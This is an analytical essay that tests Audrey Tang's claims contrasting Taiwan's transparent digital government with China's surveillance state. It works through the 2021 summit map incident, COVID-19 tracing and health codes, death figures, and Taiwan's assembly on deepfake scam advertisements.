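# Audrey Tang on Taiwan's digital democracy and China's digital authoritarianism

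## The contrast and the map shown at the 2021 Summit for Democracy

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer, born in Taipei in 1981, who served as Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs and is now its cyber ambassador. Taiwan and China both use digital technology heavily in government. Since at least 2019, Tang has argued that Taiwan uses it to make the state transparent to its citizens, while China uses it to make its citizens transparent to the state. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its territory, so few people hear a comparison of the two as being only about technology.

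Tang taught herself to program at eight, left formal education at 14 and spent the next two decades working on open-source software, according to a profile in TIME. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, and Tang told the magazine that people there see personal computing as "inherently democratic" because computers let them publish without state sponsorship and talk without state surveillance. In 2012 a group of volunteer programmers started g0v ("gov zero"), which built better versions of government websites and put them at addresses ending in g0v.tw instead of gov.tw. The new versions often drew more visitors than the originals. Tang joined soon afterwards.

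In 2014 Sunflower Movement protesters, many of them from g0v, occupied Taiwan's parliament for 24 days over a trade deal with China. Tang left her work at the California software company Socialtext to help them broadcast their message. After the government did badly in local elections later that year, the cabinet, by her account, felt obliged to hire facilitators and civic programmers from the occupation as advisers. She became one of them, a "reverse mentor". In October 2016 she joined the cabinet as minister without portfolio in charge of digital matters. She led the new Ministry of Digital Affairs from August 2022 to May 2024, and in October 2024 President Lai Ching-te's government made her an ambassador-at-large. As minister she recorded her meetings and interviews and put the transcripts online, so her remarks about China are unusually easy to trace.

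### Two directions of transparency

Tang gave an early version of the contrast in September 2019, when the journalist Melissa Chan asked about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2019), Tang replied that China's exports under the programme include the Great Firewall, its system for filtering the internet, and related technologies. She said that the Taiwanese and Chinese governments both speak of transparency but mean opposite things by it.

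In an interview that November, also on archive.tw, Tang defined digital democracy by listening. She said that radio and television let one person speak to millions, while the internet lets a government listen to millions and, more importantly to her, lets millions of people listen to one another. The interviewer then brought up China's military threat to bring home its "breakaway province". Tang answered that China was also working on digital technology, "but more as a surveillance statism, with social credit and all things like that". (Social credit is a collection of Chinese schemes for recording and punishing untrustworthy conduct.) She said it made no sense to describe the two as competing on the same track when they were moving in "opposite directions", and that in that case "the breakaway is automatic".

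Tang said that for a long time only China had run its part of the internet like a company's internal network, with the state in complete control. Now, she said, Beijing was trying to establish this model as an alternative to the norms of Europe and the Pacific.

Tang drew this contrast in a prerecorded speech to a July 2021 summit in Washington held by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government on AI. The Taipei Times reported her as saying that digital democracy means making the state transparent to its citizens, while digital authoritarianism means making citizens transparent to the state. *Digital Minister shares Taiwan experience at Washington summit*, from Taiwan Immigrants' Global News Network, adds that she said the first aims to build mutual trust and the second to monitor people. In a May 2022 interview transcribed on archive.tw (2022),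 she explained that she meant transparency in how the state makes policy as well as in the finished policy.

Tang's favourite small example is the Airbox, a cheap air-quality sensor that volunteers designed in 2015 for balconies and schools. Neighbours came to trust its readings over those of the environment ministry, which put pressure on the ministry. Tang said in archive.tw's *Interview with Rob Ricigliano and Eshan* (2021) that the natural response in Taiwan's part of the world would be to arrest the people who started such a project. Taiwan's government instead adopted the idea and set up about 2,000 of the sensors.

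Tang usually combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. Tang says the two governments use digital tools for opposite purposes, which readers can check by comparing what each publishes, collects and punishes. Tang also says the democratic approach works better, which can be judged only by results. Finally, Tang predicts that the choice between the two approaches will shape what AI is used for, and much of the evidence for that does not exist yet.

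Sara Newland, a political scientist at Smith College who studies China and Taiwan, pointed out to TIME that digital initiatives may have helped make Taiwan well governed, but that Taiwan may also have produced them because it was already well governed. Better data on the tools would not fix this problem with the comparison. The pandemic and the fight over online platforms are better places to look at results. The description comes first because the other two claims depend on it, and Tang's best-known illustration of it was a map.

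### The map of 10 December 2021

US President Joe Biden convened the first Summit for Democracy on 9 and 10 December 2021, with 110 delegations. Tang led Taiwan's delegation. Her national statement, published in *Summit for Democracy*, emphasized trust in citizens and included her slogan about fighting the pandemic with "no lockdowns" and false information with "no takedowns". On the second day, she joined a panel on countering digital authoritarianism. According to the Taipei Times, she called digital democracy the most effective answer to modern challenges and discussed the Airbox and contact tracing by text message. One of her slides was a world map from CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups founded in South Africa.

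CIVICUS rates countries on their civic space. The methodology page of CIVICUS Monitor's *People Power Under Attack 2021* (2021) defines this by how far a state's laws, policies and conduct leave people free to speak out, form groups and gather peacefully, and by how well the state protects those freedoms. Researchers combine reports from local groups, international indices and their own analysis into a score from 1 to 100, and adjust it as events happen. The scores are sorted into five equal bands, from "open" (more than 80 points) through "narrowed", "obstructed" and "repressed" to "closed" (20 or fewer).

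CIVICUS published its ratings for 197 countries and territories two days before Tang's panel. It rated only 39 as open, and they were home to 3.1 percent of the world's people. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Taiwan was the only place in Asia rated open, for the fourth year running, while China, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam were rated closed. Tang's slide showed Taiwan in green and China in red.

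The map is somewhat informative about digital government, but less so than its place in Tang's talk suggested. Under the definitions in CIVICUS Monitor's *Ratings*, people in an open country find online content uncensored and can easily get government information, while a closed state censors the internet heavily and punishes online criticism severely. These definitions fit half of Tang's contrast well, but the ratings are a poor guide to the other half, which concerns how much a government can see of its citizens. The definitions cover surveillance mainly as a means of harassing critics, so a government that collected a great deal of data on everybody but left its critics alone could still be rated open.

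CIVICUS rated Taiwan open but criticised attempts to ban books that seemed to glorify Beijing and to make displaying the Chinese flag a crime, as well as a law that restricts protests near government buildings and courts. Japan joined Taiwan in the open category in 2024, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Asia Pacific*, so Tang's statement that Taiwan is the only open country in Asia no longer holds. China remained closed in later ratings. In July 2025, CIVICUS Monitor's *Citizen groups harassed for recall vote while funding cuts impact civil society* (2025) kept Taiwan's rating at open but reported that groups involved in a campaign to recall legislators had been harassed.

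The map was on screen for about a minute. When the moderator returned to Tang a few minutes later, viewers heard her voice but saw only a still image with the caption "Minister Audrey Tang Taiwan". Viewers then saw a disclaimer that panellists' opinions were their own and did not necessarily reflect the US government's views.

*The curious case of a map and a disappearing Taiwan minister* (Pamuk, Martina and Brunnstrom, 2021), a Reuters report, cites sources who said the White House had the video cut because of a map that set Taiwan apart from China. According to these sources, showing the map at a conference hosted by the United States might seem at odds with Washington's "one China" policy, under which it takes no position on whether Taiwan is part of China. One source described a flurry of emails and an angry call to the State Department from the National Security Council, the president's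 foreign policy staff. A second source, directly involved in the summit, said the video booth operator had acted on White House instructions.

The State Department blamed confusion over screen-sharing and called the incident "an honest mistake". A National Security Council spokesman said that the White House had never directed anyone to cut the feed. Tang also told Reuters by email that she did not believe the incident had "anything to do with the CIVICUS map in my slides".

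It is hard to say who was right. At least two anonymous sources, one with direct knowledge, gave accounts that agree. The governments issued their denials on the record, but they had good reason to want the matter closed. Tang's own denial carries limited weight because she could see her slides and her connection but not the video booth. The still image and the disclaimer fit a political decision somewhat better than a technical fault, though they don't rule out a fault.

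Reuters' sources also said the slide was missing from the rehearsals, which made the National Security Council wonder whether Taiwan had planned a message. Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that it had supplied the presentation in advance, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Both statements could be true if the slide was added after the last rehearsal and before the panel. Tang's habits suggest that the slide was not a special provocation. She was already citing the rating in January 2020, in archive.tw's *Denmark delegation visits* (2020), and on other occasions she introduced it by saying she was "certainly not singling out any other country".

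A map of civil liberties could be taken for a claim about sovereignty because, on an ordinary political map, neighbouring territories in different colours are different states. The US State Department's *Taiwan* (2020), a bulletin for official mapmakers, requires them to give Taiwan the same colour as China on most maps that use colour to show sovereignty, with exceptions only where the context makes it necessary to single Taiwan out. It also forbids them to mark Taipei as a national capital or write "Republic of China", Taiwan's official name.

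The rule covers US government maps and colours that represent sovereignty, and the slide had neither. Douglas Paal, a former unofficial US ambassador to Taiwan, told Pamuk and colleagues that the colours clearly marked "the degree of democratic expression". CIVICUS had also begun rating Hong Kong separately from China that year, although Hong Kong is not a sovereign state. To satisfy the rule, Tang would have had to colour Taiwan red, which would have shown it as one of the least free places in the world. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, agreed that the guidelines did not apply but thought Washington would still want to avoid seeming to endorse the view that Taiwan is not part of China.

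The nervous officials, if they existed, had some reason for concern, because talking about Taiwan's undisputed civil liberties is also a way of talking about its disputed legal status. When the interviewer in 2019 asked about Taiwan as a breakaway province, Tang answered by contrasting it with China. On another occasion, after Beijing had condemned Taiwan's attendance at an international gathering, Tang said she was much more comfortable calling Taiwan a democracy than using a diplomatic phrase such as "self-governing island", because nobody denies that Taiwan is a full democracy.

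The Taiwanese commentator Hioe compared the interruption to the Chinese government's practice of cutting broadcasts when they touch on Taiwan. The comparison was awkward for the hosts because the panel was against digital authoritarianism.

### Beijing's answer, and what social credit does

Beijing rejects the premise that China is undemocratic. On 4 December 2021, five days before the summit opened, China's State Council published a white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*. It describes a "whole-process people's democracy" in which citizens vote directly for deputies to township and county people's congresses, those deputies elect the congresses above them, and officials consult the public on draft laws and plans, all under the leadership of the Communist Party. The State Council argues that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, and should do so by results. Hioe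 writes that during the summit, state media often presented China as a better democracy than the United States.

Much of this dispute is over a word that Tang's description doesn't need. Even if the consultations are as wide as the white paper claims, the party still decides what to consult on and what to do with the answers, with no opposition that could take office and no free press to report what happened. In the same month, CIVICUS found that China was still detaining scores of human rights defenders on vaguely worded charges. But the Chinese state is not completely opaque. Since 2008, national regulations have required its agencies to publish certain kinds of information and to answer citizens' requests for more, so it would be wrong to take Tang's formula to mean that nothing in China flows from the state to the citizen.

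The picture of Chinese surveillance also needs correcting, most of all on social credit, which Tang cited as an example in 2019. China has no national system that gives every citizen a score based on daily behaviour, although many people outside the country believe it does. Jeremy Daum, the American lawyer behind the website China Law Translate, has been saying since 2017, based on the legal texts, that no such score exists. Vincent Brussee, then at the Berlin research institute MERICS, wrote in 2021 that the social credit system was fragmented, barely digitised in many places and aimed mainly at businesses.

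Chinese courts and regulators keep separate records and blacklists. The best-known blacklist is of people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on it can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Some cities have tried points systems for residents, with mostly modest rewards. The blacklists can be harsh, and they reveal information about citizens to the public as much as to the state, but they are far from a system that watches everyone.

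Tang illustrated the phrase about citizens transparent to the state with the wrong system, though stronger examples were available. Chinese law requires people to register phone numbers and online accounts under their real identities. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a vast scale, and found that it flagged residents for behavior such as using an unusual amount of electricity. The phrase is close to literally true there, and it holds for China as a whole, with great differences by region and person.

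Because Tang defines digital democracy as listening, research on whether Chinese officials listen poses a harder problem for her. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), the political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested whether officials answer citizens who write to them online. Writing as a person in hardship, they asked 2,103 county governments for help getting welfare payments, using the counties' own websites. They randomly assigned each county either the plain request or a version in which the writer also threatened to organise collective action, threatened to complain to higher levels of government, or claimed to be a loyal, long-standing party member.

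About a third of the counties answered the plain request. Each of the two threats raised the rate by about eight to ten percentage points, whereas party loyalty made no clear difference. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly. A reply did not necessarily lead to a payment, and the study did not test how the same letter would fare in Taiwan. Still, a third is a high response rate for governments that voters cannot remove, and higher than one would expect if the state only watched its citizens.

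The threats that worked were a superior's displeasure and the prospect of unrest. Taiwan's cabinet had a further reason to listen after 2014, which Tang described when the 2019 interviewer asked about the protests in Hong Kong. The protest movements in both places did well in the local elections that followed, she said, but Taiwan's new mayors and councillors had almost full control of their budgets, while Hong Kong's councillors had much less power. The pressure on the central government was therefore weaker in Hong Kong. On this account, elections mattered most, and the digital tools gave the government a way to respond. This is close to Newland's caution, and it makes the contrast depend more on elections and a free press than on technology.

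Tang softened the description somewhat in 2023, in her nearest answer to critics who find it too simple. She was meeting three Japanese scholars and a Taiwanese colleague, and the transcript is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Katherine Chen, Narihara Satoshi, Koichi Nakano, Matsudaira Tokujin*. She said that "nearby regimes" make people transparent to the state "not entirely out of malice". In her account, those governments put safety first, keep some progress and give up participation, having decided ten years earlier that the retweet was a virus to squash. Taiwan, she said, had started from participation and looked for progress from civil society. This account is fairer than "surveillance statism" because it gives Beijing a motive that an official there might recognise, but it leaves out whose safety is at stake. Keeping people from sharing posts certainly protects the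 party from organised opposition, and may also protect the public from rumours.

Satoshi Narihara, an information law scholar at Kyushu University, then asked Tang how Taiwan's radical transparency could fit with secret work against foreign disinformation and cyberattacks. Tang granted that the government may keep operations secret, especially in a war, but she wanted a clear line between public information and secrets or private data. Even the records of her own meetings went online only after participants had had ten days to correct or redact what they had said.

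## The pandemic: Taiwan's measures and China's

Tang's main evidence that digital democracy works better than digital authoritarianism is Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic. In her national statement to the 2021 Summit for Democracy, she accused authoritarian governments of using public health to justify human rights violations. She presented Taiwan's approach of "no lockdowns" and "no takedowns" as the alternative and credited its success to people-public-private partnerships, her name for projects that volunteers start and government and business then expand. Her two examples were mask distribution and contact tracing by text message.

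Tang made a bolder case in November 2025 to Stefan Thompson, founder of the conservative media outlet Visegrád 24. According to the transcript on SayIt, she said Beijing used to claim that only an authoritarian society could lock down well and contain the virus, but Taiwan "showed conclusively" that democracy works even better. She said Taiwan lost only seven people to COVID in 2020, locked down no city in three years and had record economic growth.

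Taiwan, a democracy, contained the virus in 2020. That is enough to refute Beijing's claim if the claim is that only authoritarian states can contain a virus. To show that democracy works better, Tang would need to compare results over the whole pandemic and give some reason to think that democracy or its digital tools made the difference.

### The mask map and the 1922 messages

Taiwan ran short of masks as soon as it found its first case in January 2020. Wu (2023), in *The engineer who used Maps to help during a mask shortage*, describes watching people in Tainan queue for masks that had already sold out. He and other volunteer developers built an online map where users reported what each shop had left. Green markers showed shops with masks, and red markers showed shops without.

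The government meanwhile banned mask exports, requisitioned domestic production and rationed masks through the national health insurance card. Tang took the map to the premier, who agreed to open the insurance agency's stock data to the developers. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Digital Minister Audrey Tang gathered private sectors to use the open data* (2020) dates the agency's stock system to 6 February and reports that the public data refreshed every 30 seconds. The agency needed to know who had bought masks to ration them, but it released only the stock data.

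Open data also let outsiders find a flaw in how masks were distributed. According to a transcript from her ministry, moda, Tang told visiting parliamentarians in late 2022 that officials had thought the distribution was fair because people everywhere lived about equally far from a pharmacy with masks. Volunteers from the mapping project OpenStreetMap pointed out that in the countryside the same distance could mean hours on a bus. When a legislator raised this, the health minister asked for a better idea, and by Tang's account the government introduced pre-ordering within 24 hours. This is a good example of what she means by digital democracy, because the critics had the same figures as officials and could suggest a fix.

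Taiwan introduced contact tracing by text message more than a year later, during its first large outbreak. Businesses had been keeping visitors' details on paper or in homemade web forms. *1922 SMS*, by Tang's cabinet office, PDIS, traces the system to a QR code system in the city of Kaohsiung and to a proposal that became popular among g0v volunteers three days before the national alert of 19 May 2021. The government and the five main phone companies had the text message system running by the day of the alert.

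A shop registered online and received a QR code containing a random number. When a visitor scanned it, the phone prepared a free text message with that number, addressed to the 1922 health hotline. Once the visitor pressed send, the phone company stored the visitor's phone number, the shop's random number and the time, and had to delete them after 28 days. The shop never learned the visitor's phone number, and the phone company did not know which shop the random number belonged to.

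When someone tested positive, a contact tracer gave that person's number to the phone company and received the codes of the places they had visited. The tracer then sent those codes to all five phone companies, which alerted everyone who had checked in there at about the same time. According to PDIS's *The Gold Standard*, tracers could view the records but not save them, and the system logged each request. Anyone could look up on a website whether a tracer had seen their data in the past 28 days, which fits Tang's formula closely because it made the state's use of data visible to citizens.

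Tang told the parliamentarians that Taiwan never mandated any top-down way of tracing contacts. Tang was right about the method, since people could choose to fill in a paper form, but the government did require all businesses and public venues to record customers' contact details, as the Taipei Times reported in May 2021.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou and a search warrant in Taichung

China's health codes also used phones and QR codes, but they determined where a person could go. Hangzhou's government introduced the first, built with the payments company Ant Group, in February 2020, and other local governments soon ran their own inside the Alipay and WeChat apps. The software combined personal details with travel and health data to give each person a green, yellow or red code, which guards checked at stations, shops and housing estates. People with red codes generally had to quarantine, and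 they had little way to find out why their code had changed colour.

In June 2022, customers of small rural banks in Henan province who could not withdraw their savings set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Luo (2022) reported that several had green health codes when they left home, but the codes turned red once they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station. Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* puts the number affected at more than 1,000, while *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022), a Reuters report in The Star, puts it in the thousands.

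The city's anti-corruption authority punished five officials. According to the announcement, as quoted by Sixth Tone, two of them had decided on the red codes "without authorization" and ordered the other three to carry out the decision. Those three included the head of the local party committee's department for "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for preventing unrest, and an employee of the city's big data bureau. Two weeks after the announcement, some depositors' codes turned red again. Many turned green as soon as their owners called a city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), so a medical reason seems unlikely.

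In 2022, Tang cited the depositors' case as proof that Chinese provincial governments could lock down anyone at will. The punishments suggest that Beijing did not approve of this particular use of the codes, but they came only after the depositors had complained in public and the red codes had stopped many of them from protesting.

Taiwan had its own misuse case a year earlier, in June 2021, when Chang Yuan-sen, a district court judge in Taichung, wrote in a newspaper that he had seen a search warrant application in which police had used a 1922 message to track a suspect. The National Communications Commission, which regulates the phone companies, replied that the messages had "never been used in criminal investigations" and that only the epidemic command centre could request them. But in the same statement, reported by the Taipei Times, the commission conceded that police with an interception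 warrant could read all of a suspect's texts, including those sent to 1922.

The police confirmed that something like this had happened. In their account, summarised by the volunteer fact-checking service Cofacts, officers with a lawful wiretap saw the suspect's 1922 message, worked out the rough area and went from shop to shop comparing codes until they found the match. The court refused the search warrant because the police had used the shop code. The regulator was right that nobody had asked the command centre for data, but the messages had played a part in an investigation, which it had denied. The random codes gave less protection than their design suggested, because every shop displayed its code at the door.

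The command centre told police to leave 1922 messages out of their investigations, and the justice ministry concluded that the wiretapping law did not cover them. Tang has since contrasted this with South Korea, Singapore and Australia, which she says allowed police to use tracing data for serious crimes. The Taipei Times reported that the Taiwan Jury Association, a legal reform group, wanted the system to have a proper basis in law, and that the health minister maintained that the government was using the data "legally, legitimately and out of necessity".

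Officials in both places used pandemic data for other purposes. The Taichung case involved one suspect, already under a wiretap, and a judge independent of the police stopped the practice and told the newspapers. Officials in Zhengzhou targeted a whole group of people with a grievance, and the party later investigated its own officials. The comparison favours Taiwan, mainly because of its courts and press.

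### Tracking people in quarantine

The 1922 system did not exist until 2021, so it can't explain why Taiwan had only seven deaths in 2020. Much of the digital work in 2020 relied on tools that gave the state more information about citizens.

The best-known measure was the "electronic fence", which used signals from phone masts to check that people in quarantine stayed at home. If a phone moved away or was switched off, the system alerted police and local officials, who contacted or visited the person within 15 minutes, the Taipei Times reported in March 2020. Officials also called twice a day in case people had gone out without their phones. Fines for breaking quarantine could reach NT$1 million (about US$33,000). Quartz reported that the system monitored 55,000 people at one point. Officials had considered the tracking wristbands used in Hong Kong but thought phones were less intrusive.

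Tang defended the digital fence by saying that phone masts locate people less precisely than GPS, which preserves some privacy. The justice ministry told legislators in April 2020 that the communicable disease law authorised this use of location data, according to *Cell site location information helps digital fencing against COVID-19 pandemic*. Premier Su Tseng-chang said the system did not violate human rights, Focus Taiwan reported in *E-monitoring of quarantined persons no breach of human rights* (2021). Eigen and Wang's *Country Spotlight* (2020) found that police answering an alert saw only a name, phone number and address, and that the form travellers filled in did not make clear that phone tracking would begin on arrival.

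The largest search concerned people who were not in quarantine. On 31 January 2020, more than 3,000 passengers from the cruise ship Diamond Princess spent a day in northern Taiwan, and the ship's outbreak became known five days later. Chen, Jyan and colleagues (2020) report in *Containing COVID-19 Among 627,386 Persons in Contact With the Diamond Princess Cruise* that the government obtained location data from the five phone companies, picked out the passengers' phones and reconstructed their routes. It then identified 627,386 other people whose phones had spent more than five minutes within 500 metres of the places the passengers had visited. These people received a text advising them to stay at home and watch for symptoms, and researchers followed their health through insurance claims. The law waived the need for consent.

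All 67 people tested by the end of February were negative. Chen and colleagues, who include senior officials, point out that the group had about 7 percent fewer respiratory illnesses than the general population after adjusting for age. But because no infections were found among them, the results can't show that the exercise prevented any, and a group of people around Taipei may differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

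There is better evidence for linking health records to travel records. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund et al., 2020) explains that Taiwan added immigration data to its insurance database so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been in China. In February, health officials also searched the database for patients with severe respiratory illness but no flu diagnosis. They found 113, one of whom tested positive for COVID-19 and died that evening. Tests of his family found three more infections that officials would otherwise have missed.

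Lin and colleagues, two of whom worked for Taiwan's disease control agency, stress that no health records left the health system. *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, a legal analysis from 2020, accepts that these measures worked but doubts that a power to take "other necessary measures" covered linking national databases and analysing phone data. It also criticises the lack of any procedure for notifying people or hearing their appeals.

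The Constitutional Court took up a related problem in August 2022. It upheld research use of health insurance data in principle but ruled that the law lacked independent oversight and a way for people to opt out. It gave the government three years to fix this. The dispute began in 2012, when the Taiwan Association for Human Rights (2022) and other groups asked the insurance agency to let people withdraw, although the ruling is sometimes taken as a verdict on the pandemic measures.

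The National Health Insurance Administration answered that the data had supported more than 9,000 research papers, and it offered an interim opt-out from 12 August 2025, when the deadline expired. The legislature passed a permanent law that December, nearly four months late. People are included unless they opt out within 30 days, a default that a commentary in the Taipei Times criticised. It took citizens 13 years to win a right against the state's use of their data.

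### "No lockdowns, no takedowns"

Taiwan never confined a city's population to its homes, as China did in Wuhan for 76 days in 2020 and in Shanghai for about two months in 2022. But under an alert issued in May 2021, the government closed schools and leisure and entertainment venues across the country. The alert was meant to last nine days but lasted until late July. Tang's claim of "no lockdowns" is accurate if the word means what China did, though some European governments also used it for milder restrictions.

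The claim of "no takedowns" holds up less well. A special law, extended twice by the legislature and in force until mid-2023, set penalties of up to three years in prison for spreading false information about the epidemic if it caused harm. Taiwan CDC's *Spreading fake news is a legal offense* (2020) warned people not even to forward unverified information. Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' freedoms, counted at least two people convicted under the law in the year to May 2021. Police also used an older public order law, under which one person had to pay NT$5,000 (US$175) for claiming on Facebook that New Taipei City was in lockdown.

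The sentences were mostly light, and some of the defendants had done more than innocently pass on rumors. *Hualien man sentenced to three months for spreading COVID-19 rumors online* (Wang and Liu, 2022) describes a man who had opened more than 20 accounts under false names and, according to prosecutors, had received propaganda training in China. The court suspended his three-month sentence. But at least one post was taken down. The government-run Taiwan Immigrants' Global News Network reported that a Vietnamese immigrant in Taipei had to remove it after it caught the attention of police. The slogan describes the government's general reluctance to make platforms delete posts, but not what could happen to the people who wrote them.

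### Deaths after 2020 and the other explanations

Tang's figure of seven deaths is correct, but it covers only the first year. Taiwan had about 850 deaths by the end of 2021, most of them from that summer's outbreak, when few people had received a vaccine. The Omicron variant then spread too fast for contact tracing, and the government dropped the 1922 check-ins in April 2022. By the end of that year about 15,000 people had died, or roughly 650 per million.

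China officially recorded hardly any COVID deaths in 2021 and just over 5,200 in total before it abandoned its zero-COVID policy. It did so in December 2022, shortly after protests against the policy, and then reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in five weeks. The World Health Organization said that China's figures understated the true impact, partly because its definition of a COVID death was too narrow. Hong Xiao and colleagues at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center used Chinese university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the first two months after the policy ended, with a range of about 0.7 to 4.4 million.

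Which government did better therefore depends on which Chinese figure one believes. The official count is under 50 deaths per million, far below Taiwan's. The Seattle estimate is about 1,300, twice Taiwan's reported rate, but it measures excess deaths, which include people whom a count of confirmed cases misses. Taiwan registered over 20,000 more deaths from all causes in 2022 than in 2021, and including these brings the two rates much closer. Taiwan probably lost a smaller share of its people, and it certainly published more trustworthy figures, but its advantage was smaller than the figure of seven deaths suggests.

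Some explanations for Taiwan's early success have little to do with digital democracy. Taiwan is an island of about 24 million people. The 2003 SARS epidemic killed 37 people there, by Lin and colleagues' count, and left it with airport fever scanners, plans for a command centre and a public used to wearing masks. Officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Taiwan barred Wuhan residents on 23 January and all Chinese visitors two weeks later, and closed its borders to most foreigners in March. Because so few cases got in, it had little need for a lockdown.

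Results in other countries suggest that regime type is a poor predictor of pandemic deaths. Tang told the parliamentarians that perhaps only New Zealand had done better than Taiwan, but New Zealand is also an island democracy, and it imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns. Vietnam, a one-party state with long land borders, reported 35 deaths in 2020, while many rich democracies lost tens of thousands of people. Democracy may still have helped Taiwan, where public trust made quarantine easier to enforce and the memory of martial law gave the government a reason to avoid lockdowns. Neither is evidence that the mask map or other civic technology kept deaths low.

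Tang's economic claim needs a similar correction. Taiwan's economy grew by about 3 percent in 2020, slightly outpacing China's for the first time in three decades. In 2021 it grew by more than 6 percent, its fastest growth since 2010 but not a record.

Tang also told Thompson that presidential approval had risen from 9 percent in 2014 to more than 70 percent in 2020 "just by trusting the people". The first figure comes from a 2013 poll on Ma Ying-jeou, and the second is for Tsai Ing-wen, a president from the rival party, at the height of Taiwan's success against the virus. Tsai's rating followed elections, the protests in Hong Kong and the virus much more closely than anything Tang's office did. It fell below 30 percent after her party's defeat in the local elections of November 2018, when Tang had been in the cabinet for two years and the online petitions and meetings Tang credits were already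 running. It recovered in 2019 as the Hong Kong protests made voters more wary of Beijing, peaked in the spring of 2020, and dropped below half again during the outbreak of 2021.

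## Platform rules: answering Chinese influence campaigns without censorship

Tang says Beijing wants people in Taiwan to believe that "democracy only leads to chaos". In her interview with Thompson on SayIt, she said that Chinese campaigns caricature both sides of an argument because their main goal is to destroy trust between people and in the democratic process. She said Taiwan resists this without censorship or takedowns. According to Tang, the research institute V-Dem has ranked Taiwan as the world's top target of information manipulation for 12 years, and another ranking lists Taiwan's internet as the freest in Asia.

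V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks specialists on each country how often foreign governments use social media to spread false or misleading information there, rather than counting attacks. They answer on a five-point scale from "never" to "extremely often", and a statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for experts who rate more harshly than others. "Top target" means that Taiwan has the worst score. The score doesn't show which government was responsible or whether anybody believed the falsehoods, and the experts rated the earlier years in retrospect. Specialists on Taiwan also think about Chinese interference more than most specialists think about foreign interference elsewhere, which may make Taiwan's score worse. Still, Taiwan would be unlikely to rank worst year after year if it didn't face serious campaigns.

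The internet ranking is from Freedom House, which scores countries out of 100 on access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Its 2024 report gave Taiwan 79 points, the highest in Asia, and China 9, the joint lowest in the world. The scores support Tang, but the report covers only the period up to May 2024, and Taiwan has since blocked a large social media platform.

### The assembly on deepfake advertisements

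Tang's best example of an answer without censorship started as a response to fraud. In early 2024, scammers were buying social media ads that used AI-generated videos of celebrities such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. That March, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about the scams. Thousands of people volunteered, according to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, and a lottery picked a group of 447 that matched the population's demographics.

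Participants met online in 44 rooms of about ten people. Tang described the method in an August 2025 conversation with Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, published on archive.tw. Software from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab replaced a human moderator. It prompted quiet people to speak, cut off interruptions after a few seconds and checked whether a group was ready to move on. Language models sorted the transcripts during the discussions so that organisers could read a package of proposals back to participants the same day. Tang said they looked for packages that made everybody slightly happy and nobody very unhappy. She mentioned one technique, the proportional veto core, which lets any group remove a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the participants and keeps the options that no group removes.

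The participants wanted platforms to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams and to pay for losses caused by deepfakes they had run. They also wanted the government to slow down services that ignored the rules. By Tang's account, a legislature with no majority party then passed a law on digital signatures in May and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. Advertisers must now prove who they are. If someone loses $7 million to an unsigned advertisement, she told Thompson, the platform owes the full amount.

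The lottery could balance age, sex and region but not willingness to take part. When Truex asked whether some groups had been hard to bring in, Tang answered "not at all" and pointed to cheap broadband in remote areas. Broadband gives people access but doesn't address lack of interest or trust, and people who have learned to distrust unexpected text messages may well have ignored the one inviting them to take part.

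It is also unclear how much the assembly changed the law. Kuan-Wei Chen (2025), in *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance*, describes a strategy that began before the assembly. In 2022 the government proposed a general platform law modelled on the European Union's Digital Services Act. The bill died after a backlash against the powers it gave the executive, in a society that remembers authoritarian rule. The government then turned to narrower laws on subjects such as fraud, which nobody defends. The assembly may have supplied the details and the political cover for something officials already wanted. It also gave them evidence they had lacked in 2022 that ordinary people would accept tough rules for platforms.

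Tang has described the result in different ways. She told Truex that there was "essentially no" deepfake advertising left in Taiwan. In *Democratization*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Tang (2026) made the stronger claim that there were "just no deepfake ads anymore" on social media. In mid-2026 she told a German journalist that impersonation scams had fallen by more than 94 percent over the previous year, but she gave no source or starting figure (transcript on archive.tw).

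Official figures make "none" hard to believe. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or about 380,000 a month. Not all of them were deepfakes, and removals can rise because a company is looking harder. A steep fall in celebrity impersonation is plausible because advertisers now have to identify themselves, but the ministry's count neither confirms nor refutes Tang's percentage.

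### One percent a day

A liability law is of little use against a foreign company that ignores it. Tang proposes slowing connections to the company's servers by one percent for each day it refuses to comply, until its customers go elsewhere. This approach is appealing because the pressure starts low, grows predictably and stops when the company complies. Taken literally, though, the schedule would reduce connection speeds to zero on the hundredth day, blocking any company that still refused.

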